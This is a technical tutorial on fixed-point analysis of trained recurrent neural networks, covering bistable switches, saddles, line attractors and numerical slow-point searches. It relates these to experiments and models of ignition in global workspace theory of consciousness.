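# Fixed-Point Analysis of Trained Recurrent Networks: Finding Bistable Attractors and Testing for Ignition-Like Dynamics

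## Recurrent networks, fixed points and bistability

A recurrent neural network is one whose next state depends on both its current state and its input. Its units are connected in loops, so activity triggered by an input can continue after the input ends. Engineers have used these networks for speech recognition, translation and other sequence tasks, and neuroscientists use them as simplified models of brain circuits that hold something in memory or make a choice. A training algorithm adjusts the connection weights until the network's outputs are right. Working out the mechanism by inspecting the trained weights is usually impractical, since a network of 1,000 units can have a million of them.

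Fixed-point analysis treats a trained network as a dynamical system, one whose state changes over time by a fixed rule, and looks for its fixed points, the states at which the change stops. Sussillo and Barak (2013) developed the method for trained networks in *Opening the Black Box*. They hypothesized that the fixed points, stable and unstable, and the motion near them can reveal how a network does its task. A survey, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), traces the current line of work back to them. The same analysis is relevant to ignition, the sudden, widespread and sustained activation that global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, links to conscious access.

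### The update rule and training

In discrete time a recurrent network is a rule that takes a state and an input and returns the next state:

h_next = F(h, u)

Here h is the state, the list of all unit activations at one moment, u is the input at that moment, and F includes the network's weights. The state of a 64-unit network is a list of 64 numbers, which is a point in a 64-dimensional state space. As the network runs, its state traces a path through this space.

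The continuous-time version gives the speed of the state instead of its next value:

dx/dt = −x + W r + B u, with r = tanh(x)

The vector x holds the activations. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps each unit's output r between −1 and 1. The matrix W holds the connections between units, and B holds the connections from the input. The term −x is a leak, which makes a unit's activation decay towards zero when nothing else acts on it, leaving about 37 per cent after one time constant. Time is measured in time constants from here on.

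The continuous and discrete versions are closely related. BrainPy's *Dynamical system analysis for RNN*, a tutorial from a software library for brain modelling, turns the continuous equation into discrete steps with the Euler method, which multiplies the rate of change by a short time step and adds the result to the current state. If the time step equals the time constant, the old state and the leak cancel, and the next state is W tanh(x) + B u.

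Researchers train a network on a cognitive task by choosing inputs and correct outputs that imitate a laboratory experiment, measuring the network's error, and changing the weights to reduce it. In the BrainPy example, the inputs carry evidence for two options and a network of 64 units has to indicate the correct one. After twenty rounds of training, the network chose correctly on about 87 per cent of the time steps that called for a choice. Backpropagation through time, the usual way to compute the weight changes, treats the run as a deep network with one layer per time step and passes the error backwards through it. The error measure covers only the outputs, so, as Sussillo and Barak point out, it specifies what the network should do but not how.

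### A unit with two resting states

One unit that excites itself is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. Give it a self-connection of strength 2:

dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) + u

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged while the input is held constant. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) explicitly defines a fixed point for a given input, and a different input generally has different fixed points. For this unit with u = 0, the fixed points are the three solutions of x = 2 tanh(x), which are 0 and about ±1.915.

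A fixed point is stable if a small push away from it dies away and unstable if the push grows. Near a fixed point, the velocity is roughly the push times the slope of the right-hand side, which here is −1 + 2 sech²(x), where sech²(x) = 1 − tanh²(x). At x = 0 the slope is +1, so the fixed point is unstable. At ±1.915 the slope is about −0.834, so both points are stable. A stable fixed point is the simplest kind of attractor, a state (or set of states) to which all nearby states return. In discrete time, the slope of F is the factor by which one step multiplies a small push, so stability requires it to lie between −1 and 1. With full-length steps, the slope is 2 at the origin and about 0.166 at the outer points, so the origin is again unstable and the outer points are stable.

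An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all states that end up at it. With no input, every positive starting value goes to 1.915 and every negative one to −1.915, so zero is the boundary between the two basins. The unit is bistable, meaning that it has two attractors under the same input. Which one it occupies depends on its past, so it can store one bit.

Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, start by modeling a nerve cell with the same equation, replacing 2 with α and using synaptic current as the input. For α up to 1, the cell has one resting state. Above 1, positive feedback exceeds the leak near zero, so the origin becomes unstable and two stable states branch off from it. The paper also proves the corresponding result for a discrete-time cell, which for α above 1 is bistable only in a finite range of inputs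 around zero.

### How much input the two states survive

For the unit with self-connection 2 that range follows from a short calculation. Stable and unstable fixed points alternate along the line, with slopes of opposite sign. As the input changes, a stable and an unstable point can approach each other, and they meet where the slope is exactly zero:

2 sech²(x) = 1

Then sech²(x) = 1/2, so tanh²(x) = 1/2, tanh(x) = ±0.707 and x = ±0.881. A fixed point also requires u = x − 2 tanh(x), which gives u = 0.881 − 1.414 = −0.533 for x = 0.881 and u = +0.533 for x = −0.881. Two stable states therefore coexist only when |u| is below about 0.533.

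| Input u | Low stable state | Unstable state | High stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | none | none | 3.698 |
| 0 | −1.915 | 0 | 1.915 |
| −0.3 | −2.257 | 0.321 | 1.516 |
| −0.5 | −2.472 | 0.670 | 1.104 |
| −0.6 | −2.577 | none | none |

As u decreases from 0, the high state falls and the unstable state rises until they merge at a state value of 0.881 and disappear. A change in the number or stability of fixed points is called a bifurcation, and one in which a stable and an unstable point merge and disappear is a fold or saddle-node bifurcation. *Neural integrator*, which models nerve cells that can be bistable, divides the input axis accordingly: below the bistable range the cell is off regardless of its history, above it the cell is on, and within it the firing rate can take two values.

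The same calculation for a self-connection of any strength w above 1 gives a limit of √(w(w−1)) − arcosh(√w). This limit rises from 0.078 at w = 1.25 to 0.533 at w = 2 and 1.303 at w = 3, so stronger feedback makes the switch more robust.

Suppose the input u rises slowly from −1 to 1 and then falls slowly back to −1. On the way up, the unit stays in its low state until u passes 0.533, where that state disappears and the activation jumps to about 2.5. On the way down, it stays in its high state until u falls below −0.533. At u = 0, the activation is therefore −1.915 on the way up and +1.915 on the way down. This is hysteresis: the state at a given input depends on the direction from which the input reached that value. Hysteresis requires bistability in some range of the parameter, as *Exploring Neuronal Bistability at the Depolarization Block* (2012) notes for dynamical systems in general.

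Lynch and Borresen (2016), in *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules*, produced the hysteresis loop in a simulated neuron that keeps half its activation from one step to the next and excites itself with weight 3. They ramped the neuron's bias, a constant added input, up and down in steps of 0.01, starting each run where the previous one had ended. Their formula for the edges of the bistable region puts the jumps at biases of about −1.29 going up and −1.71 coming down. Only one branch would have appeared if every run had started from the same state. They say bistability requires nonlinearity and feedback, and any network with recurrent connections and a squashing function has both.

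### Switching the unit with a pulse

With the input held at −0.3, the three fixed points are −2.257, 0.321 and 1.516, with slopes of about −0.914, +0.807 and −0.649. The unstable point at 0.321 is the threshold between the basins. The unit is in its low state, 2.58 below the threshold. The high state is only 1.20 above it, so the negative background input has made the high state easier to disrupt.

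A brief extra input of 2.0 raises the total to 1.7. At that value only one resting state exists, the high one at 3.698, and the unit starts to climb towards it. What happens when the pulse ends depends on where the unit has got to. If it has passed 0.321 it settles at 1.516, and if it has not, it falls back to −2.257. The time it needs is the integral of 1/speed over the distance:

T = ∫ dx / (−x + 2 tanh(x) + 1.7), from x = −2.257 to x = 0.321

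The speed starts at 2.0, drops to about 1.17 as the unit passes −0.881, and returns to 2.0 at the threshold. The integral gives the time to reach the threshold, about 1.79 time constants. A pulse of 1.7 time constants leaves the unit at about 0.15, and it drops back. A pulse of 1.9 takes it to about 0.55, and it keeps rising after the pulse ends. Lengthening the pulse by about a tenth therefore changes the final state by 3.77.

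A pulse that is too weak cannot switch the unit on, however long it lasts. The low state exists, and the unit stays in it, while the total input is below 0.533, so with a background of −0.3 the pulse must exceed 0.833. A pulse of 0.5 moves the unit from −2.257 to −1.660 at most. Switching the unit off takes a weaker pulse at this background, since any negative pulse stronger than 0.233 will do it if it lasts long enough.

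*Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) describes the same behaviour in the discrete-time neuron, which has identical fixed points. Inputs below a critical size, which grows with the self-weight, never change the sign of the activation. Larger inputs change it in a finite number of steps, and stronger inputs take fewer steps.

### Saddles and separatrices

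In a single unit, the border between two basins is one point, which is a repeller because it repels in the only direction available. Larger networks can have a kind of fixed point that a single unit cannot. Adding a second unit, y, that has no connections and only leaks, so that dy/dt = −y, makes the state space a plane. With u = −0.3, the three fixed points keep their x values and all have y = 0.

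A state near the middle point now moves towards it along the y direction and away from it along the x direction. A fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along at least one is called a saddle. States that start with x exactly 0.321 move along the vertical line to the saddle and stay there. States to the left of the line end up low, and states to the right end up high. This line is the separatrix, the boundary between the two basins of attraction. In a network of N units with two attractors and a saddle between them that repels along only one direction, the separatrix has N − 1 dimensions and is generally curved, so there may be no single unit whose activation serves as the threshold.

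With several units, the Jacobian replaces the single slope in describing motion near a fixed point. It is the matrix of partial derivatives of the update, with one entry for each pair of units. Each eigenvalue acts as the slope along one direction in state space. Here the eigenvalues are +0.807 and −1. In continuous time, a fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and a saddle has eigenvalues with both positive and negative real parts.

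Sussillo and Barak regard saddles with few unstable directions as especially informative. States from a large part of the space can approach such a saddle along its many stable directions, then move to one of two attractors depending on which side they leave from. Running the network forwards will not normally reveal a saddle, because any small deviation carries the state away, so finding one in a trained network takes a numerical search.

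### Why a stable memory is hard to train

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, observe that when the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix is below 1 in magnitude, a tanh network has a single attractor at the origin, and any information an input has put into the state dies out exponentially. A network that starts training in this regime must pass through a bifurcation to learn to hold a bit indefinitely. In a one-unit network, the self-weight has to cross 1.

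Training can still be difficult after crossing it. Bengio and colleagues trained their one-neuron switch on a minimal task. Each sequence began with a few adjustable input values, followed by noise, and the neuron had to finish near 0.8 or −0.8 depending on the sequence's class. With sequences of 20 steps, training rarely succeeded if the noise was strong or the initial self-weight was small. With longer sequences, it succeeded extremely rarely.

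The reason is that backpropagation multiplies one slope per time step to calculate how an early state affected the final error. At the resting state of the unit with self-weight 2, the slope is 0.166, so after ten steps the product is below one part in ten million. The contraction that protects the memory from noise therefore also shrinks the gradient that training depends on to almost nothing. Close to a threshold, the gradient can instead become very large, because a tiny change in a weight may send the state to the other attractor. Pascanu and colleagues identify the crossing of such basin boundaries as one source of exploding gradients.

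Vecoven and colleagues got around part of the problem by building cells that can switch between having one stable state and having two. Their networks had to reproduce the first value of a noisy sequence 600 steps later, a task on which guessing gives an error of about 1. A version whose cells also adjusted one another's feedback reached 0.0005, while two standard designs, the gated recurrent unit and the long short-term memory network, stayed near 1. The simpler version, in which each cell had feedback only from itself, averaged 0.158 over three runs, with a spread just as large. But the gated recurrent unit's error fell to about 0.04 on the same test after training on sequences in which the value could appear at any position. It was therefore able to hold a value that long, but training on long gaps alone had not produced the weights to do so.

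### Storing a graded value

A switch holds one of two values. Some tasks call for a quantity that can take any value, such as the running total of evidence for one option over another. Take the tanh away from the feedback and give the unit a self-connection w:

dx/dt = −x + w x + u

When w is exactly 1, the feedback cancels the leak and dx/dt = u. The unit adds up its input over time and holds its value when the input stops, so every value of x is a fixed point without input. These points form a line attractor, a continuous line of resting or nearly resting states. In a single unit the line is the whole state space, so there are no states outside it to attract. With the leaking unit y included, states off the line return to it with x unchanged and stay there.

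With w = 0.99 the equation becomes dx/dt = −0.01x + u, and the stored value decays with a time constant 100 times the unit's own. About 90 per cent of it remains after 10 of the unit's time constants and 37 per cent after 100. A single attractor at zero replaces the line attractor. In discrete time, as in the linear example that Pascanu and colleagues use, the activation after t steps is its starting value times w^t. For w = 0.99 and t = 100, that factor is 0.366. With w = 1.01, the value grows without limit.

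The same error has little effect on the switch. Lowering its self-connection from 2 to 1.98 moves the resting states from ±1.915 to ±1.892, and they last just as long. A constant stray input of −0.3 shifts the switch's resting states, as in the table, whereas the perfect integrator drifts downwards at 0.3 per time constant for as long as the input continues. The switch also returns to its resting state after a small push, while the integrator adds the push to its total.

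Training rarely produces a weight of exactly 1, but few tasks need one. With w = 0.99, a unit's state decays by only about 2 per cent over a trial of two time constants, which few tasks would penalise. Sussillo and Barak note that few realistic tasks require infinite memory or precision, so a slow point, a state that barely changes on the time scale of the task, can be an adequate solution. The 64-unit decision network in the BrainPy tutorial had an approximate line attractor made up of slow points, along which evidence accumulated while the stimulus was on.

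## What ignition would look like in a network's state space

Global workspace theory began as Bernard Baars's psychological account of consciousness. In his account, many specialised processes run in parallel without our awareness and exchange information through a single workspace of limited capacity. Information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, simulated a neural version, in which the workspace consists of neurons with long connections linking many distant brain areas.

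Ignition is the event by which a stimulus gains conscious access, meaning that it enters a person's stream of consciousness and the person can report it. The stimulus sends activity up through the sensory areas. If enough of it reaches the workspace neurons, they excite one another and the areas that drove them, and activity jumps to a high level that outlasts the stimulus. If too little arrives, the activity dies away and the person does not notice the stimulus. The one-unit switch behaves in much the same way, except that ignition has to involve a large part of the brain.

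### Hits, misses and lost signals

The evidence comes mostly from stimuli at the limit of perception. Subjects sometimes detect a very faint spot or sound (a hit) and sometimes don't (a miss). The stimulus is the same both times, so the difference must arise in the brain. In many such experiments, activity in early sensory areas grew roughly in proportion to stimulus strength, whether or not the subject detected the stimulus. Activity in frontal and parietal cortex was all-or-none, appearing on hits and lasting a few hundred milliseconds.

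Van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold for conscious report*, tracked a visual signal through the brains of monkeys. A faint circle appeared for 50 milliseconds on half of the trials. After a 450-millisecond delay, the monkey looked at where the circle had been, or at a separate dot to report that there had been none. They recorded from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, V4, a later visual area, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They expressed the activity on misses as a percentage of the activity on hits at the same contrast, over the first 300 milliseconds.

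For the hardest stimuli this figure was 46 per cent in V1 and 14 per cent in V4, so most of the signal was lost within the visual areas. For the easiest stimuli it was 83 per cent in V4 and 22 per cent in the prefrontal cortex. An easy stimulus that the monkey missed therefore produced activity in the visual areas at least as strong as a hard stimulus that it detected, but the signal was lost further on. Only prefrontal activity separated hits from misses at every contrast, although V1 and V4 also responded more strongly on hits.

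The signal got lost between V1 and V4 even when the researchers bypassed the eye by stimulating V1 electrically, which makes the monkey see a small flash. V4 responded more on trials in which the monkey reported the flash. Part of the variation was already present before the stimulus. A combination of measures such as pupil size, brain rhythms and firing rate predicted hits and misses with close to 60 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50.

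These results fit ignition, but the experiment could not separate seeing from responding, because the monkey answered with an eye movement and these prefrontal neurons help to plan eye movements. Van Vugt and colleagues acknowledge that their design did not distinguish the regions needed for conscious experience from those needed for report.

### One cluster of trials or two

Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, designed an experiment that deals with this problem. Twenty people heard vowels in continuous noise while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. They heard the vowels at five levels around the threshold of hearing, with 160 trials at each level and another 160 with noise alone. In one session they identified each vowel and rated how audible it was, and in the other they heard the same sounds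 without any task involving them.

To reduce the 64 electrode signals to a single number, the researchers trained a classifier for each person and each moment to tell the loudest vowels from noise alone. A trial's distance from the classifier's decision boundary measures how much the brain's response resembles its response to a clear vowel. They then compared three descriptions of how these numbers are distributed:

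- In the null model, the sound has no effect, and all trials come from the same bell-shaped distribution.
- In the graded model, each sound level has one bell-shaped distribution, whose mean rises with loudness along a curve that may be S-shaped.
- In the bifurcation model, trials at each level fall into two clusters. With probability β, which rises with loudness, a trial belongs to a high cluster, and otherwise it belongs to a low cluster centred on the activity for noise alone.

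For every 30-millisecond window, the researchers fitted each model to four fifths of a person's trials and scored it on the remaining fifth, so that models with more parameters had no automatic advantage. Up to 250 milliseconds after the vowel, the graded model was the most probable. For most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds, the bifurcation model had a probability above 95 per cent of being the most common in the population. After that, the graded model was ahead again.

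The variability of the trials gives a simpler test. If the two clusters lie a distance d apart and each has standard deviation σ, the variance over all trials is

σ² + β(1 − β)d²

If the cluster means are d = 4σ apart, the standard deviation across trials is σ when no trial is in the high cluster, 2.24σ when half are, and σ again when all are. Variability should peak near the threshold of hearing, where the same vowel is heard on some trials and missed on others. There is no reason to expect this peak from a graded response. Sergent's group found it in brain signals from 200 to 250 milliseconds onwards and in every participant's audibility ratings.

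The cluster to which a trial probably belonged also predicted whether the person would report hearing the vowel, although the researchers had not used the reports to fit the model. A similar split appeared in the session without a task, at somewhat louder sound levels. In that session, people were asked at random moments what was on their mind, and the split predicted whether they would say it was the sound. The P300, a large brain wave that earlier versions of the theory had treated as a sign of conscious access, disappeared in the same session. Sergent and colleagues conclude that it reflects decision processes.

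Their use of the word bifurcation needs care, because they measured a division of trials into two groups, not a change in fixed points. A brain with one resting state could also produce two groups if attention lapsed on some trials and blocked the sound early. Bistability is a good explanation of their data, but scalp recordings cannot show the fixed points.

### How a brief stimulus tips a bistable circuit

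The fixed points of a simulation can be inspected directly. *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues, 2025) models 40 areas of the macaque cortex, using measured connections between them. Sergent and Dehaene co-wrote it, and Dehaene also built the model in the monkey study, so much of this evidence comes from proponents of the theory.

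To see what determines whether the result is a hit or a miss, they reduced the model to a single area with one excitatory and one inhibitory population. Two variables describe its state, one for each population's effect on its targets, so the state space is a plane. Each variable has a nullcline, the curve of states at which that variable stops changing. The fixed points lie where the two nullclines cross.

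Before the stimulus, the curves cross at three points: a stable state with excitation near 0, an unstable one near 0.2 and another stable one near 0.5. The area rests in the low state.

The stimulus adds input to the excitatory population and lifts its nullcline. The low and middle crossings disappear, leaving only one stable state, at high activity. The area's activity starts to move towards that state, and noise makes it move faster on some trials than on others.

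When the stimulus ends, the nullclines return to their original positions and again cross at three points. If the area's excitation is still below the unstable state, it falls back to the low state, and the trial is a miss. If it has passed the unstable state, it continues to the high state without further input, and the trial is a hit. A stronger stimulus lifts the curve further and makes a hit more likely.

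This is how a pulse switches the one-unit system, with 0.2 as the threshold. The paper calls the middle state a repeller, but in a plane, the fixed point between two stable states in an arrangement like this must be a saddle, and 0.2 is the exact threshold only for states that cross the separatrix at the saddle.

The 40-area model behaves similarly on a larger scale. A 50-millisecond current into V1 raised activity there in proportion to the current's strength, and V1 then returned to baseline. On hits, frontal and parietal areas reached a sustained high state of about 40 spikes per second at around 200 milliseconds, while on misses they fell back to near their baseline of 5 or less. Hits and misses at the same stimulus strength differed only in the random noise. The researchers had adjusted the model so that one prefrontal area would be bistable, and in the resulting model about 17 areas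 were bistable.

With other connection settings, activity either always returned to baseline or persisted across the whole cortex, including the sensory areas. A bistable network therefore does not necessarily have the selective pattern seen in the experiments. The model also leaves out cortical layers, connection delays and subcortical structures such as the thalamus.

The idea that detection depends on two stable states predates this model. Deco, Pérez-Sanagustín and colleagues (2007), in *Perceptual detection as a dynamical bistability phenomenon*, applied it to experiments in which monkeys reported whether they had felt a vibration. Deco and Rolls (2009) show that random spiking in a network with a limited number of neurons affects how long the network takes to reach an outcome and which outcome it reaches, and so whether it detects a signal on a given trial.

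### An ignited state that ends

The high state in the Klatzmann model lasts until the trial ends or the model's vigilance signal is switched off, but in Dehaene and Changeux's simulation of spiking neurons, ignition lasts only 200 to 300 milliseconds. Their network has four levels of areas, with connections running both up and down. A very brief stimulus sent a short wave of activity up through the levels. When the stimulus lasted longer than a critical duration, the higher areas sent enough activity back down to keep the lower ones active, and a second peak of firing followed. Disabling the downward connections eliminated the second peak.

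The network received the same 15-millisecond stimulus, close to the critical duration, 100 times. Firing during the second peak fell into two groups, one very low and one high. The simulation contained no true randomness, so the network's state when the stimulus arrived entirely determined the outcome. The critical duration depended on a background current that represents how awake the system is. It was about 5 milliseconds when this current was high and over 30 when it was low. At still lower levels, no stimulus could cause ignition.

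Ignition ended because the neurons adapted, so that the longer they fired, the harder it became for them to continue. With adaptation removed, the high activity lasted almost indefinitely. The one-unit switch shows how adaptation can remove a fixed point. With a self-connection of 2, its high state exists only while the total input is above −0.533. If a slow adaptation current builds up while the unit is active and is subtracted from an input of zero, the high state disappears once the current exceeds 0.533, and the unit drops to the low state.

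This unit has two stable states when the adaptation current is held fixed at a small value. If the current is instead part of the state and free to grow past 0.533, the high state is no longer a fixed point. The same network can therefore count as bistable on a scale of 100 milliseconds and as having one resting state on a scale of seconds.

### Why a steep detection curve is not enough

The proportion of stimuli that a subject detects usually rises with stimulus strength along an S-shaped, or sigmoid, curve. The Klatzmann model produces such a curve, and Dehaene and Changeux suggest that the threshold for ignition may explain the curves found in human experiments. It is tempting to argue in the other direction, from a steep curve to two stable states. The one-unit equation shows that this does not work:

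dx/dt = −x + w tanh(x) + u + noise

Set the self-connection w to 0, which leaves one resting state. Starting from 0, a pulse of strength s that lasts 1.79 time constants takes the unit on average to s(1 − e^(−1.79)), or 0.833s. Suppose that noise during the pulse scatters the result around this average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that an observer reports a detection whenever x is above 1.67 at the end of the pulse. The probability of detection is then

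P(detect) = Φ((0.833s − 1.67)/0.1)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is itself a sigmoid curve.

The switch with self-connection 2 and a background input of −0.3 starts in its low state and receives the same pulses and the same noise. A pulse of 2.0 takes it, on average, exactly to its threshold at 0.321. The feedback amplifies the noise during the pulse, and a linear approximation gives a scatter of about 0.28 at the end of the pulse. Here, a detection means that the unit then settles in its high state.

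| Pulse strength | One resting state and a fixed cut-off | Two resting states |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.9 | 20% | 19% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2.2 | 95% | 97% |

These curves are too similar to distinguish with any realistic number of trials. A steep curve doesn't show that a unit has two resting states either. Halving the noise in the unit without feedback raises its detection rate at a strength of 2.1 from 80 to 95 per cent, but the unit still has one resting state.

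The unit with the cut-off is a small version of signal detection theory, the standard account of how people detect weak signals. In that theory, a stimulus produces a noisy internal signal, and the observer reports the stimulus if the signal exceeds a criterion. Van Vugt and colleagues suggest that this criterion might be the amount of activity needed for ignition, which would make the two theories compatible. The detection curve alone cannot show whether they are right.

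Later activity does distinguish the two units. At the end of a pulse of 2.0, each unit's activations form a single cluster across trials. Ten time constants later, if the noise stops with the pulse, the unit without feedback is back at zero on every trial, while the switch is at −2.257 on about half of the trials and at 1.516 on the others. Similarly, Sergent and colleagues point out that the graded and bifurcation models of brain activity can both give a steep rise in average activity, but differ in the spread across trials.

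### The case for transient trajectories

All the models so far treat conscious perception as a state where the network settles, at least for a while. Baria, Maniscalco and He (2017) argue in *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception* that it is a path through state space. Eleven people judged the tilt of a faint striped patch and said whether they had seen it, while sensors outside the head recorded their brains' magnetic fields. They reported seeing the patch on about half of the trials. On the others, they still judged the tilt correctly 62 per cent of the time, so some unconscious processing took place.

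Baria and colleagues treated the readings of the 273 sensors as a point in a 273-dimensional space and kept the five directions with the most variation, which together accounted for about 72 per cent of it. In activity below 5 cycles per second, the paths of seen and unseen trials were already apart 700 milliseconds before the patch appeared. After it appeared, the paths of seen trials sped up sharply, reaching their top speed at around 400 milliseconds, while those of unseen trials sped up much less. The distance between the two was greatest at 500 to 750 milliseconds. Since the trials were most distinct while the activity was changing fast, they conclude that a steady state is the wrong description.

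A network that settles in a second attractor should move fast during the jump and then slow down, and its distance from the unseen trials should stay large after it stops. In the recordings, speed returned to baseline after about one second, while the distance remained significant for two. The lasting distance may reflect a settled state, but it could also be left over from the difference that existed before the stimulus. Faster activity, at 5 to 15 cycles per second, slowed down on seen trials from about 250 milliseconds to 1.25 seconds, which looks more like settling.

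The accounts may also describe different parts of the same brain. In the Klatzmann model, a frontal and parietal pattern that is stable from about 100 to 400 milliseconds coexists with changing activity elsewhere, and sensors outside the head pick up a mixture of signals from different areas. But if Baria and colleagues are right, a search for a second attractor would find nothing in a network with the relevant property, because the network would have one resting state and two bundles of paths leading back to it, one much longer than the other.

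### A checklist for a recurrent network

The brain studies and models suggest five properties to look for in a recurrent network, biological or artificial. Fixed-point analysis can test for some of them.

| Property | What fixed-point analysis can show | What needs another method |
|---|---|---|
| Two stable states under the same input | Both states and their stability, with the input held constant | Whether ordinary stimuli ever lead to both |
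| A threshold between them | A saddle between the two states | Which stimuli carry the network across |
| Late activity in two clusters for identical near-threshold stimuli | Nothing directly | Many noisy trials, with one-cluster and two-cluster models compared at each moment |
| Persistence after the input ends | A high state that is stable under the input that follows the stimulus | How long a temporary high state lasts |
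| Spread to many parts of the network | Which units differ between the two states | Whether the other parts receive and use the information |

For the first row, the analysis has to hold the input at one value, normally the background value before and after the stimulus, because a network that has one stable state for each of two inputs is merely responding to its input. One of the two states should also be the network's resting state, since ignition requires bistability between activity and its absence. A network trained to choose between left and right may instead have an attractor for each choice. *The stabilization of visibility for sequentially presented, low-contrast objects* draws the same distinction for human vision, in which a faint line is visible when self-excitation holds its neural representation above threshold and invisible when the representation stays below, with no competing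 percept.

Most trained networks are deterministic, so the same input from the same starting state gives the same result every time. To test whether trials form clusters, the experimenter has to add noise or vary the starting state. This variation should itself form one cluster, because otherwise two groups at the output may only reflect two groups at the input, as when attention lapses on some trials.

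Persistence does not need to be permanent, as the adaptation example shows. If a network has slow variables, it helps to run the analysis once with them held fixed and once with them free. Perturbing the state and ramping the input up and down are further ways to test whether the network has two states and a threshold.

The one-unit switch has the first four properties, but nobody would describe it as a global workspace. The case for ignition therefore depends heavily on spread, which is the hardest property to check from fixed points. Comparing the high and low states unit by unit shows how much of the network changes. But in a small network where every unit connects to every other, nearly all the units may change, because the network has no separate parts for information to spread between. If a network does have separate parts, one can cut the connections between them and see whether the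 high state survives, as Dehaene and Changeux did with the downward connections in their model.

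## Searching a trained network for fixed and slow points

A graph of the one-unit switch's equation shows its three fixed points, but a network of 1,000 units has 1,000 coupled equations, too many to graph this way. Sussillo and Barak search for the fixed points of such a network by minimising a single number.

### Why running the network misses saddles

Running a network forwards leads to its attractors and away from its saddles. Running it backwards in time finds repellers but still misses saddles, because the directions that attracted now repel. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a system of two variables:

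dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The system has attractors at (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2) and a saddle at (0, 0). Near the saddle, a deviation along the unstable direction grows at a rate of 0.366 per unit of time. Suppose a simulation starts on the path that leads into the saddle, with a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶. After about 100 units of time, the error has grown to about 1, and the state is moving toward one of the attractors.

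The remedy is to stop following the network's motion and look for states where the motion is slow. Write v for the velocity of the state or, in discrete time, for its change in one step, F(h, u) − h. The speed function is

q = ½|v|²

The function q is a sum of squares, so it is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. Close to a fixed point, the velocity is approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of v and δ is the displacement from the point. So q is approximately ½|Jδ|², which increases in every direction unless J has an eigenvalue of zero. Squaring removes the sign that distinguishes attraction from repulsion, so attractors, saddles and repellers are all local minima of q.

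The one-unit switch with a background input of −0.3 shows the difference. At x = 0.5 the velocity is +0.124, so the unit moves up towards its high state at 1.516. But q also increases with x there, so gradient descent on q moves down and stops at the unstable fixed point at 0.321. Every search that starts between −0.881 and 0.881 ends at this point. Searches that start above this range end at the high state, and those that start below it end at the low state.

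### Freezing the weights and holding the input

The search adjusts the network's state and must keep the trained weights fixed. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower q by altering the network. rnntoolkit, a software package for analysing recurrent networks, therefore switches off the gradients of all weights before the search starts. A simple way to check that the weights have not changed is to run the task again afterwards, which should give the same outputs as before.

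Next, choose the input to hold constant, since it determines which fixed points the search can find. Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero for tasks with brief pulses separated by long silences, because they wanted to know what the network does between pulses. If the input is held at a pulse's value instead, the search can miss the memory states. For example, the one-unit switch has only its high state during a strong pulse.

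Their sine-wave generator, by contrast, has to be searched with its input held constant, because the input stays on for as long as the network oscillates. They trained a network of 200 units to produce a sine wave whose frequency depended on that input. There were 51 input values, from about 0.25 to 1.25, and the target frequencies ran from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per second. They ran a separate search for each input value.

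Each of the 51 searches found a fixed point in the middle of the corresponding oscillation, and each point existed only with its input. Every point had two unstable directions and 198 stable ones. A state near such a point spirals outwards, and the rotation rate calculated from the Jacobian there agreed closely with the target frequency, although the network's state stayed far from the point. A search with the input set to zero would have examined dynamics that never occurred during the task.

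Networks that read text have no natural background input, since every step brings a word. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, examined a network that judges whether Yelp reviews are positive. Each word enters as a list of zeros with a single 1, so the all-zero input they used in their analysis corresponds to no word. The analysis still found a line of approximate fixed points, and the state's position along it stored the current judgement. But words such as "not" pushed the state off the line for 5 to 10 steps and changed the effect of the words that followed. To explain this, they had to analyse the network at states that were not fixed points.

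### Choosing the starting states

q usually has many minima in a large network, and which one a search reaches depends on where it starts. Sussillo and Barak took their starting states from the network's own activity during the task, because fixed points near that activity are the most likely to explain it.

A random sample of that activity can still be a poor set of starting points. If the one-unit switch spends 99 per cent of its time resting in one of its two states, about 594 of 600 randomly chosen states lead the search back to the attractors, and only the few recorded in transit can lead it to the unstable point. Sussillo and Barak therefore made sure that the recorded activity of their memory network covered every possible transition between memories before they drew 600 states from it.

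How many starts are enough depends on the fixed point that is hardest to reach. If a fraction p of starts leads to a given point, the probability that n starts all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.5 per cent of starts lead to a given point, a search with 600 starts misses it about 5 per cent of the time. If only 0.1 per cent do, the search misses it about 55 per cent of the time, and reducing that to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 starts. Since the true fraction is unknown, the practical test is to repeat the search with new starts and see whether new points appear. A list in which several points were each found only once is probably incomplete.

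### Minimising q and setting a tolerance

Sussillo and Barak used a general-purpose Matlab minimiser and supplied the gradient of q and an approximation to its curvature, JᵀJ, which becomes exact as the search approaches a fixed point. Curvature matters because q can curve much more sharply in some directions than in others. If J is symmetric with eigenvalues of −1 and −0.01, q is 10,000 times more sharply curved along the first direction than along the second, because JᵀJ squares the eigenvalues. Gradient descent with steps small enough for the first direction barely moves along the second. Networks with an approximate line attractor have this problem.

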